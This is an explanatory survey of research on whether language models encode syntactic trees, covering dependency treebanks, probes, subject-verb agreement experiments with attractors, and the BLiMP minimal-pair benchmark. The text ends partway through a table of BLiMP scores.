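# Recovering syntactic trees and agreement from contextual word embeddings

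## Sentence trees, agreement and word vectors

A language model is a program that takes part of a sentence and computes how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next or to fill a gap. Engineers train such models on large amounts of raw text, without grammatical labels or rules. Sentences have syntax, a structure that governs how words combine into phrases and that linguists usually draw as a tree. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have asked whether models trained only to predict words also learn this structure. They have examined the probabilities that models give to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the lists of numbers that models compute for each word while making predictions.

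One short sentence is enough to introduce most of what this work takes for granted: "The keys to the cabinet rattle".

### The tree and the verb

A dependency tree is a diagram of a sentence in which each word except the root attaches to one other word, its head. *Universal Dependencies* (de Marneffe, Manning and colleagues, 2021) informally describes the head as the main word of its phrase. The head of "the keys to the cabinet" is "keys", because the phrase refers to keys and not a cabinet.

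In the full sentence, "rattle" is the root, and "keys" attaches to it as its subject. The first "the" attaches to "keys" as its article, and "cabinet" attaches to "keys" as a noun modifier. "To" and the second "the" attach to "cabinet". The Universal Dependencies guideline for such modifiers, *nmod*, shows the same structure in "the office of the president".

Three measurements recur throughout the research. Tree distance is the number of edges (head-to-dependent links) on the path between two words in this tree. Depth is a word's tree distance from the root. Linear distance is the number of positions between two words in the sentence, counted from one word to the other regardless of the tree.

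| Word | Head | Depth (tree distance to "rattle") | Linear distance to "rattle" | Tree distance to "cabinet" | Linear distance to "cabinet" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | keys | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| keys | rattle | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| to | cabinet | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| the | cabinet | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| cabinet | keys | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| rattle | none (root) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The distances contain nearly all the information in the tree. Six words make fifteen pairs, and the five pairs at tree distance 1 are the five edges. The distances don't show which end of an edge is the head, but the head is always the word with the smaller depth. Here "rattle" has depth 0 and "keys" has depth 1, so "keys" depends on "rattle".

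In "The keys to the cabinet rattle", "cabinet" is the noun closest to the verb in word order, but "keys" is closest in the tree. This difference matters because English present-tense verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the key rattles" and "the keys rattle". A rule based on word order, such as "match the nearest noun before the verb", picks "cabinet" and produces the ungrammatical "The keys to the cabinet rattles". A hierarchical rule, meaning one stated over the tree, matches the verb to the noun attached to it as subject and produces "rattle". Lengthening the sentence to "The keys to the cabinet in the hall rattle" moves "keys" from four positions away from the verb to seven, but the tree distance between them stays at 1.

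Both rules give the right answer for "The keys rattle", so a model that gets it right could be following either. The rules give different answers when a sentence contains an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb whose number differs from the subject's. Linzen and colleagues therefore built their 2016 agreement experiments around such sentences.

Agreement depends on more than the tree, though. In "The key and the lock rattle", the usual dependency analysis attaches "key" to the verb and "lock" to "key". The head of the subject, "key", is singular, but the verb is plural because the agreement rule must also account for the coordination.

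### Treebanks

Experiments need a treebank, a collection of thousands of sentences whose trees people have checked. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes the classic English treebank, the Penn Treebank, after its first three years of work. It held over 4.5 million words of American English. Software tagged each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and annotators corrected the tags. There were 36 tags for words and 12 for punctuation and symbols. For over half of the text, a parser (a program that computes sentence structure) then proposed a simplified analysis, which annotators also corrected. The Penn Treebank marks phrases with nested brackets and does not link words to their heads, so researchers who need dependency trees convert the brackets by rule.

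Universal Dependencies (UD) is a project that began in 2014 to annotate dependency trees consistently across languages. It now has more than 600 contributors. Its release list, *Download UD treebanks*, shows 10 treebanks in 10 languages in January 2015, 129 in 76 languages in November 2018, and 339 in 186 languages in November 2025. The May 2026 release, *Universal Dependencies 2.18* (Zeman and colleagues, 2026), contains about 2.3 million sentences. This growth later allowed researchers to run tests first designed for English on dozens of languages.

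To stay consistent across languages, UD makes content words the heads and attaches function words such as "to" and "the" to them. The project's statement of principles, Universal Dependencies' *Syntax*, acknowledges that many versions of dependency grammar do the opposite. In the running example, those versions attach "to" to "keys" and "cabinet" to "to", which puts "cabinet" three edges from the verb instead of two. UD favors content words because languages differ most in their function words. The English sentence "the dog chased the cat from the room" has eight words and its Finnish equivalent has four, because Finnish has no articles and expresses "from" with a case ending. With content words as heads, de Marneffe and colleagues can draw the same three central links in both sentences, from the verb to the dog, the cat and the room.

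Some edges are pure convention. Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Dependencies v2*, list 37 types of relation and say that many of them, including those for coordination and certain fixed expressions, are technical devices for forcing a flat structure into a tree. A model whose internal structure followed a different but equally defensible grammar would therefore score lower against UD trees. The edge between "keys" and "rattle" depends much less on convention, since it stays the same when the convention about prepositions changes, and English marks it on the verb.

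### How a model turns words into vectors

A neural network computes with numbers, so each word enters it as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Widely used methods of the early and middle 2010s, such as word2vec and GloVe, gave every word in the vocabulary one fixed vector, so "rattle" the verb and "rattle" the baby's toy had the same one. Fixed vectors cannot hold a sentence's tree. In the running example, the two occurrences of "the" have identical vectors if we ignore capitalization, so no procedure that works from those vectors alone could attach one to "keys" and the other to "cabinet".

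A contextual word vector is the vector that a model computes, at a given layer, for a word in a particular sentence. The model takes in the whole sequence of words w₁, …, w_N and returns vectors h₁, …, h_N, so the same word can have a different vector each time it occurs. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, compared GloVe and contextual vectors for "play". The nearest neighbours of its GloVe vector were words like "playing", "game" and "football". With contextual vectors, the vector for a baseball fielder's "play" was closest to that of "play" in another sentence about sport, and the vector for a Broadway "play" was closest to that of "play" in another sentence about theatre.

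Most current models compute these vectors with a transformer, a network built from a stack of similar layers. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the 2018 paper on OpenAI's first GPT model, write the procedure in three lines:

- h⁰ = word embedding + position embedding
- hˡ = block(hˡ⁻¹), for each layer l from 1 to n
- P(next word) = softmax(hⁿ × the transposed embedding matrix)

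The model starts with a fixed vector for each word and adds a vector for its position. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every word's vector with a weighted mixture of information from other words, using weights computed from the vectors themselves. A small network then transforms each word's vector separately. The output of one layer is the input to the next. After the last layer, the model compares a word's vector with the embedding of every word in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

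The first GPT had 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. If each word of the running example counts as one unit (models split rarer words into pieces), the six words yield 78 vectors, counting the input layer, or about 60,000 numbers. None of these numbers is set aside to record a word's head, so if the vectors encode the tree, they do so because it helped with prediction.

Three models of 2018 set the terms of the early research, and they differ mainly in which words can influence a given vector.

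ELMo, from Peters and colleagues, is the only one of them that uses recurrent networks instead of a transformer. These networks process a sentence one word at a time and carry a running state. One runs forwards and predicts the next word, while another runs backwards and predicts the previous one. At "keys", the forward state depends only on "The keys", and the backward state only on "keys to the cabinet rattle". ELMo joins the two states end to end. It gives three vectors per word, one from an input layer based only on spelling and one from each of two recurrent layers above it. The input layer's vector contains no context, which makes it a convenient baseline.

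*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google model trained to fill gaps in text. The model predicts a randomly chosen 15% of the word pieces using the text on both sides. In "The ___ to the cabinet rattle", for example, the verb after the gap is evidence that the missing noun is plural. Training replaces 80% of the chosen pieces with a mask symbol, but because real text contains no masks, it replaces 10% with random words and leaves 10% unchanged. The smaller BERT has 12 layers and represents each word piece with 768 numbers per layer, while the larger has 24 layers and uses 1,024 numbers. Both learned from about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, and were also trained to judge whether one passage followed another in the original text.

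GPT-style models, like most large language models built since, predict the next word from the words to its left. In such a model, the vector for "keys" depends only on "The keys", so it is the same whether the sentence continues with "rattle" or "are missing". Any trace of the link between subject and verb can appear only from the verb's position onward. When BERT receives the complete sentence, however, the input to every vector already includes the plural form "rattle". Finding that "keys" and "rattle" are closely related in BERT therefore does not show that the model could have predicted the right form.

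### Why the question arose in 2018 and 2019

These models used no parse trees, yet they did well on tasks that seemed to need grammar. Adding ELMo vectors to existing systems gave the best results yet on all six tasks that Peters and colleagues tried, and BERT did the same on eleven. One of those eleven tasks was to judge whether English sentences in the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability are acceptable. The best earlier system scored 35.0 on a correlation scale where 100 is perfect. GPT, by Radford and colleagues, scored 45.4, and the larger BERT scored 60.5.

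Such scores were suggestive but hard to interpret, because each model had received further training on about 8,500 labelled sentences before the test. The results therefore mix what the model learned from raw text with what it learned from the labels. There was also an argument that raw text might be enough for a model to learn syntax. The 2019 essay *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the words "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one who has run out. A model that links "was" to "chef" will predict the next sentence of the story better than one that links it to "store". Researchers could now check whether models had learned to use such links, since the teams behind ELMo and BERT had publicly released their trained models.

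### What a model prefers and what a probe can read

One way to check is to look at the model's predictions. A researcher gives a GPT-style model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compares two next-word probabilities, P(rattle) and P(rattles). The model passes if P(rattle) is larger, even if both are tiny because thousands of other words could come next. The essay calls this observational evidence. Its advantage is that it tests the model on the task it was trained for and needs no theory of how the model does that task, but for the same reason it doesn't reveal the mechanism.

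The other way is to look inside the language model with a probe, a small model trained to predict a property, such as a word's head, from another model's vectors. The researcher runs treebank sentences through the language model, keeping its internal settings fixed, and records each word's vector at some layer. The researcher then trains the probe on one part of the treebank, which supplies the correct answers, and measures the probe's accuracy on sentences not used in training. The essay calls this constructive evidence, because a successful probe is itself a method for extracting the property.

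Peters and colleagues ran an early probe of this kind on ELMo. They trained a linear classifier to predict parts of speech in the Wall Street Journal portion of the Penn Treebank. The classifier computes a weighted sum of a vector's numbers for each possible tag and chooses the tag with the highest sum. They chose a linear classifier because it adds little capacity of its own, so its accuracy should mostly reflect information in the vectors. It was right 97.3% of the time using the first recurrent layer and 96.8% using the second, against 97.8% for the best purpose-built tagger in their comparison. These results are impressive for tagging but are weak evidence about trees. Many words have the same tag almost wherever they occur ("the" is an article in any sentence), and knowing that "cabinet" is a noun does not reveal that it attaches to "keys". Later probes tested for the tree itself, including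 the structural probe, which looks for tree distances in the geometry of the vectors.

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* acknowledges that a probe's success shows that a property is present in a form the probe can extract, but not that the model learned it. The training labels come from a treebank, and a sufficiently powerful probe might learn the grammar from them by itself. A probe's failure doesn't show that the property is absent, because it could be present in a form too complicated for the probe to extract.

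Either kind of evidence can also occur without the other. A model could prefer "rattle" because it tracks the first noun in the sentence, even if its vectors encode no tree. Or a probe could recover the edge between "keys" and "rattle" from vectors whose tree-like part has no effect on the choice of verb. Distinguishing these cases requires an intervention, which means changing the model's internal vectors or units to see whether its behaviour changes.

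## Subject-verb agreement as a test for hierarchical structure

The correct verb form depends on the tree, and a nearest-noun rule fails whenever an attractor is the last noun before the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet rattle". A model that reliably chooses the right form in such sentences cannot be relying on that rule. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) turned this into a test and argued that success would strongly suggest that a model can master hierarchical structure. The review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (Linzen and Baroni, 2020) calls agreement a paradigmatic example of the idea that sentences are "structures, not strings".

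The strength of this argument depends on which alternatives the test sentences rule out. The nearest-noun rule is only one way to choose a verb form without a tree. A model could match the verb to the first noun in the sentence, which also gives "rattle". It could use meaning, since keys are more likely than cabinets to rattle. It could have learned that "keys" and "rattle" often occur together, or it could favour whichever verb form is more common in its training text. Most agreement experiments since 2016 are designed to rule out one of these shortcuts.

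### Labelled training and plain word prediction

Linzen and colleagues trained a small LSTM, the type of recurrent network that ELMo also uses, to predict whether a present-tense verb would be singular or plural from the words before it. They collected about 1.35 million Wikipedia sentences containing such a verb. They used only 9% for training and kept 90% for testing, because the constructions that matter most are rare.

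The LSTM was wrong in just 0.83% of the test sentences, but this is weak evidence that it had learned syntax, since a second network that received only the common nouns, in order, was wrong in just 4.2%. The gap was much larger when the last noun before the verb was an attractor. The full LSTM then erred in about 6% of sentences and the nouns-only network in 46%. In sentences where every noun between the subject and verb was an attractor, the LSTM's error rate rose from 4.1% with one attractor to 17.6% with four, while the error rate of the nouns-only networks rose as high as 84%.

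With a single attractor, the LSTM's error rate was 3.2% when no relative clause intervened and 9.9% when one did. The rate rose to 25% when the relative clause lacked an opening word such as "that", as in "The landmarks this article lists here are...". So the network had learned something about clause boundaries, but it relied heavily on the words that mark them.

These results came from a network trained on examples labelled with the verb's number. Linzen and colleagues also trained an LSTM of the same size to predict the next word, and compared the probabilities it gave to the singular and plural forms of the verb. Its overall error rate was 6.78%, eight times that of the network trained with labels, and it did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A much larger language model from Google, with about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), still had an error rate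 of 28.5% on sentences with one attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone does not teach a network this kind of dependency.

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) soon overturned that conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained LSTMs only to predict the next word, using 90 million words of Wikipedia per language. On Linzen's attractor sentences, their English model greatly outperformed the Google model and came close to the network trained on labels. They credit careful tuning of the network's size and training settings, though they could not tell which settings made the difference. The 2016 failures were therefore specific to two networks and are not good evidence about what networks can learn from word prediction.

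### Sentences without meaning

In their main experiment, Gulordava and colleagues removed meaning as a cue to agreement. They chose sentences from Universal Dependencies treebanks in which at least three words separate two words that agree. They replaced every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and inflection, making nine nonsense versions of each sentence. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The final verb, "finds", must still be singular because its subject is "it", but the meanings of the other words no longer help to predict this.

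The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50. The five-word LSTM could use only the five most recent words. The count-based model relied on how often sequences of up to five words had occurred.

| Language | Original sentences | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonsense | Five-word LSTM, nonsense | Count-based model, nonsense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italian | 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 78.0 | 52.8 |
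| English | 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 58.2 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 85.7 | 56.8 |

The weak results of the count-based model make memorized phrases an unlikely explanation. But the five-word LSTM came within about three points of the full model in Hebrew and Russian, so nearby cues account for much of the accuracy in those languages. Words between the two agreeing words can also indicate number. In one Italian construction, the intervening adjectives agree with the same noun as the target does. The Russian set contains no subject-verb pairs, only other kinds of agreement. English shows the largest benefit from long context, 16 points, but that figure comes from only 41 original sentences and two constructions. In one of those, where an embedded clause separates the subject and verb, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7% when the sentences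 were made nonsensical, so the English model was evidently relying a good deal on meaning.

Meaning also helps people. Gulordava and colleagues gave the Italian sentences to native speakers, who chose the right form 94.5% of the time in the original sentences and 88.4% of the time in the nonsense versions. The LSTM was less than three points behind on both.

### Templates, BERT and GPT-2

Treebanks contain few difficult sentences, so Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, used templates to generate about 350,000 minimal pairs. The pairs cover agreement, reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that need a negation. For sentences with two nouns, the templates produce all four combinations of singular and plural. Marvin and Linzen trained an LSTM on a 90-million-word Wikipedia corpus from Gulordava and colleagues and counted it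 correct when it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. They also asked people recruited online which sentence of each pair was more acceptable.

*Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) ran the same sentences through BERT, masking the verb and comparing the model's scores for the singular and plural forms. Goldberg had expected BERT to do badly, because a transformer represents word order only through the position vectors added to its input. BERT's scores are not strictly comparable with the LSTM's, because BERT also receives the words after the verb and was trained on more text. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) tested the largest version of GPT-2, which uses only the words to the left, on a subset of the templates.

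| Position of the verb | Example | LSTM (%) | BERT Base (%) | GPT-2 XL (%) | People (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next to its subject | The author laughs | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| In a complement clause | The bankers knew the officer smiles | 99 | 83 | 89 | 93 |
| After a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles | 57 | 85 | 96 | 85 |
| After a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater smile | 56 | 84 | 97 | 88 |
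| After an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love *swims* | 50 | 89 | 99 | 85 |
| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents *love* swims | 84 | 95 | 98 | 78 |

A nearest-noun rule gets every complement-clause sentence right, and every verb inside an object relative clause. On the three "after" rows it scores exactly 50%, because it is right only when the two nouns share a number. A first-noun rule scores 100% on the "after" rows and 50% on the other two types. The LSTM's scores look like those of the nearest-noun rule. In sentences such as "The authors that the minister likes laugh", with a plural main subject and a singular noun nearer the verb, it was right only 18% of the time, compared with 77% for people. Marvin and Linzen suspect that Gulordava's sentences were easier than theirs.

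GPT-2 XL scores 89% or more in every row, which neither rule about noun order can do. This is better evidence that the model is sensitive to the tree than a high score on attractors alone. But the model could still be using a patchwork of rules, such as skipping nouns that follow a preposition and treating "that" as the start of a new clause. With such rules, it would respond to the tree in the sentences people usually write without having a general way to compute it.

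Goldberg found that BERT got agreement right in 96% to 97% of Linzen's Wikipedia sentences, whether they contained one attractor or four. On the English nonsense sentences, the smaller BERT scored 83% and the larger one 80%, compared with 74% for Gulordava's LSTM.

### The choice of verb

Marvin and Linzen's templates use only a few verbs, such as "laugh", "swim" and "is tall". Newman and colleagues point out that a score from so short a list doesn't show whether the model can apply agreement regardless of the verb, or whether the verbs it would actually produce in that position tend to have the right form. They propose a separate score for each question. Let c be the model's context, ℓ₊ the correct form of a verb and ℓ₋ the incorrect form.

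- Ordinary score: 1 if P(ℓ₊ | c) > P(ℓ₋ | c) for the chosen verb, otherwise 0.
- Equally weighted score: the average of that 1 or 0 over a long list of verbs.
- Model-weighted score: Σ P(ℓ₊ | c) ÷ Σ [P(ℓ₊ | c) + P(ℓ₋ | c)], with both sums running over the same list.

Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", but "exists" a higher probability than "exist". Testing only "be" gives a perfect score, while the equally weighted score across both verbs is 0.5. If "are" and "exist" together receive 70% of the four forms' total probability, the model-weighted score is 0.7.

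When a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, GPT-2 XL scored 96% on the chosen verbs. On a list of 1,265 verbs, it scored 76% when all verbs counted equally and 84% when they were weighted by the model's own probabilities. After an object relative clause, BERT's accuracy was over 94% for verbs within the top 90% of its probability and under 80% for extremely improbable ones. So these models usually write grammatical sentences, but they do not apply agreement evenly to every verb.

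An agreement error does not necessarily mean that a model has failed to represent the tree. Choosing a verb form takes at least two steps, finding the subject and identifying which form of the verb is plural, and an error can come from either. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) separated the two sources of error in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* by training BERT from scratch on Wikipedia, so that they knew how often each word appeared in its training data.

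On natural sentences, BERT's error rate was 8.8% for subjects and verbs that had never occurred together in a training sentence and 3.3% for pairs that had. On nonsense sentences, the rates were 17.6% for unseen pairs and 15.6% for seen ones. A model that had only memorized pairs would have a 50% error rate on unseen ones, so memorization cannot be the main explanation for BERT's accuracy.

The frequency of the verb forms had a far larger effect. "Combat" is 102 times as common in the training text as "combats", partly because it is also a noun. In nonsense sentences, BERT's error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common. To establish the cause, Wei and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 60 verbs, put back a controlled number, and retrained the model. When both forms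 were equally frequent, errors fell steadily as the number of examples grew. Probes on BERT's vectors linked these errors to verb forms whose number BERT had not learned. Learning a form's number seemed to take 10 to 100 examples. When one form greatly outnumbered the other, the probes could still read the rarer form's number from its vector, but BERT often predicted the more common form.

Wei and colleagues conclude that BERT behaves like a system that has the agreement rule but sometimes misclassifies the words it applies to, and that it also favours common forms, which this account does not explain. When agreement is used as a test for tree structure, errors on rare verbs are therefore poor evidence that a model failed to find the subject, and a high score on common verbs may be partly due to their frequency.

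### Dependencies inside dependencies

Object relative clauses put one subject-verb pair inside another, and linguists have long treated such nesting as a hallmark of human language. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tests how well models handle it. In "The keys that the man holds are red", the inner verb directly follows its subject, while in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", three words separate them.

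Four GPT-2 models of different sizes made almost no errors on the inner verb in the short sentences. In the long ones, all four fell below chance when the inner subject was singular and both other nouns were plural. For example, they tended to give "hold" a higher probability than "holds" after "The keys that the man near the cabinets". Distance cannot fully explain these errors, because the models stayed above chance on the outer verb, which is further from its subject. A rule of agreeing with the nearest noun cannot fully explain them either, because the GPT-2 models did not fall below chance when the inner subject was plural and both other nouns were singular. All the models made more errors with singular subjects than with plural ones, and that bias probably added to the effect of the two plural nouns.

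The phrase "unlike humans" in the title is based on an earlier study by some of the same researchers, in which Italian speakers found the inner verb harder than the outer one but still performed above chance on it. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a 2022 follow-up by Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers are fundamentally limited in handling long-range nesting.

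Andrew Lampinen replied in 2024 that the comparison was uneven because the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had received only the sentences. When he put two or eight example sentences before each test sentence, the large model in his study outperformed people on almost all of the nested structures, according to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026). Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, instead cite his study as showing that even a large model such as DeepMind's Chinchilla often fails on harder grammatical tasks.

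Lampinen's result is better evidence on whether models have a fundamental limit. A few examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters, so they can clarify the task but can hardly add a missing ability to track nested subjects. GPT-2's below-chance scores are real, but they come from small models tested without such examples.

### Model errors and human errors

People make agreement mistakes too, and psychologists call the most common kind agreement attraction. Speakers say "The key to the cabinets were rusty" more readily than "The key to the cabinet were rusty", and readers slow down less at the wrong verb when the noun before it is plural. An attraction error therefore doesn't prove that a speaker lacks grammar, and it seems fair to judge models the same way. A closer match between human and model errors might even suggest similar processing.

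LSTMs' agreement errors only partly match people's. People make many more errors with plural attractors than with singular ones, whereas the LSTM that Linzen and colleagues trained on labelled examples showed only a slight difference. Marvin and Linzen found a sharper contrast between people and an LSTM in object relative clauses. In "The farmer that the parents love swims", people often chose the wrong form of "love", apparently confusing its subject with the main subject, "farmer". Their LSTM did better than people on "love" but much worse on "swims". They infer that nearby nouns interfere most in the network, while in people the interference depends on a noun's grammatical role.

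*Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) gives the most thorough comparison with human readers, covering eleven transformers of up to 4 billion parameters. It measures surprisal, −log₂ P(word | preceding words), which psychologists assume rises with reading time. In sentences like "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed", the plural attractor ("posters") lowered the surprisal of "were" by 2.4 bits on average, making the wrong verb about five times as probable. All eleven models showed this effect, as human readers do. Nine also showed an effect with plural subjects that the reading experiments had not found.

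None of the models still matched human readers on object relative clauses. The human readers showed the same pattern as before, but the models diverged from one another. The two Gemma-3 models, which include the largest in the study, differed most from the human results. Von der Malsburg and Padó suggest that people retrieve the subject from a limited memory, while a transformer's attention covers the whole context. They also suggest that models may show attraction because their training text contains people's attraction errors. If so, a human-like error would be weak evidence of how a model finds the subject.

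### Small models of 2025 and 2026

Recent work focuses less on whether models can handle agreement and more on how they learn to do so. Michaelov and Arnett followed models of 14 million to 410 million parameters through training, with ten separately trained copies of each size. At first the models gave "is" a higher probability than "are" almost regardless of the subject, because "is" is more common. Then they began matching the verb to the word just before it, which raised accuracy for plural subjects followed by plural nouns and lowered it for singular subjects followed by plural attractors. Later, accuracy rose in all conditions together. The average score hid most of these changes because gains in one condition offset losses in another. The first two stages are shortcuts that the test was meant to exclude, and Michaelov and Arnett leave open whether the models finally learn a general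 rule or use ever longer contexts.

Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, removed the textual link between noun and verb. They added a new singular word and a new plural word to the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, which accepts images as well as text, and trained only the vectors of those words. The captions were identical for both words, so only the pictures, which showed one imaginary creature or several, distinguished singular from plural. Both models then chose the right verb form more often than chance with zero to three attractors, although accuracy was lower than with familiar nouns and fell as attractors were added. The experiment is strong evidence that number works as a general category in these models and is not tied to particular word pairs. It is weaker evidence about the tree, because attractors still caused errors.

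Hobbs and McCoy propose in *Collocational bootstrapping* (2026) that word pairs may nonetheless help a model learn the general pattern in the first place. If "dogs" often appears with "bark" in the training text, the pairing helps reveal which noun is the subject of "bark", even when another noun is closer. Pairings that are too predictable would give a learner no reason to generalize, and completely random ones would give no clue to the subject, so Hobbs and McCoy used artificial grammars to look for a useful level of predictability in between. On this view, evidence that a model relies on familiar pairs does not show that it has failed to learn a rule.

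The models in these studies are small because Michaelov and Arnett needed saved copies from early in training, and von der Malsburg and Padó chose sizes that had best matched human reading times in earlier work. These models' error rates are a poor guide to those of the largest current models.

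## Minimal pairs and what a sentence's probability shows

Agreement is only a small part of English grammar, and a model could handle it correctly but still get much of the rest wrong. *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), applied the same method to many of the topics that syntax textbooks cover. It contains 67,000 pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

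The test needs no extra training on labelled sentences, but it assumes that a sentence's probability reveals something about its grammaticality. Linguists have disputed this assumption since the 1950s.

### How BLiMP works

Linguists wrote 67 templates, which fall into 12 groups. Each template isolates one contrast, and a program filled it 1,000 times from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. The two sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary items and differ in at most one, because extra length and rare words lower a sentence's probability whether or not it is grammatical.

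Filling templates by program sometimes produces odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues argue that this does no harm because both sentences in a pair are equally odd. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) criticizes both the implausible sentences and the low structural variety. Low variety looks like the more serious problem. Sentences from one template are not independent tests, since a shortcut that happens to suit the template will succeed on nearly all of them.

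To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues showed five pairs from each template to 20 English speakers, who chose the more acceptable sentence. The majority agreed with the label on 96.4% of pairs, and individuals agreed 88.6% of the time. The lower figure is usually reported as the "human score" on BLiMP. It reflects lapses of attention that a majority vote mostly removes, so a model that scores 89% has not necessarily learned every distinction that English speakers make.

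### Scoring a sentence

A next-word model gives a sentence w₁, …, w_N the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, and so on. Researchers add logarithms instead of multiplying, because the product is tiny:

log P(s) = Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

BLiMP compares these totals for whole sentences, whereas many agreement experiments compare only the two verb forms. If "are numerous" is much more common than "is numerous", "The cats are numerous" can get the higher total even when the model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The cats". The words after the critical point can also reverse a correct preference, which often happened with Transformer-XL, one of the models that Warstadt and colleagues tested. The methods gave similar results, though, when averaged over many templates.

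BERT and other masked models cannot use this formula, since they predict a word from both sides. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, evaluated a substitute called the pseudo-log-likelihood. They mask each token (a word or piece of a word) in turn, record the log probability of the correct token given all the others, and add up the results:

PLL(s) = Σ log P(wₜ | all the other tokens of s)

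The pseudo-log-likelihood is not the logarithm of any sentence's probability, as their example "San Francisco" shows. GPT-2 predicts "San" with no context, with a log probability of −7.749, and then "Francisco" from "San", with −0.944, for a total of −8.693. RoBERTa, a masked model similar to BERT but trained on more text, predicts "San" with "Francisco" already visible, with a log probability of −0.006, and "Francisco" with −1.000, for a total of −1.006. The pseudo-log-likelihood therefore depends more on how well the words fit together than on how often people would write them, which is arguably an advantage when the question is about grammar.

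*A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) corrects a flaw in the original method. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and each piece is easy to guess when the other two are visible, so a rare word gets an inflated score. When scoring a piece, Kauf and Ivanova also mask the later pieces of the same word. This raised BLiMP accuracy from 84.2% to 84.7% for the smaller BERT and from 86.5% to 87.5% for the larger RoBERTa. These gains are small, but many reported differences between models are also small.

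### What models score

Guessing would score 50% on the original test. A count-based five-word model scored 61.2%, the LSTM from Gulordava and colleagues 69.8%, and a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters 81.5%. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for six newer open models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right, with the lowest and highest scores of the six.

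| Group | Example (grammatical / ungrammatical) | LSTM | GPT-2 | Six newer models | Individual people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted themselves / herself | 92 | 100 | 98–99 | 98 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs | 85 | 93 | 91–93 | 92 |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla | 80 | 89 | 79–88 | 91 |
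| Irregular forms | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle | 89 | 84 | 90–96 | 97 |
| Ellipsis | … and Stacey cleans a few / a few important | 68 | 87 | 82–89 | 85 |
| Control and raising | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping | 67 | 81 | 74–81 | 84 |
| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself | 74 | 80 | 78–81 | 87 |
| Filler-gap | Brett knew what / that many waiters find | 74 | 81 | 67–78 | 87 |
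| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark | 73 | 78 | 65–73 | 90 |
| Negative polarity | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over | 52 | 79 | 67–72 | 88 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys | 65 | 71 | 62–76 | 87 |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 47 | 71 | 64–72 | 85 |

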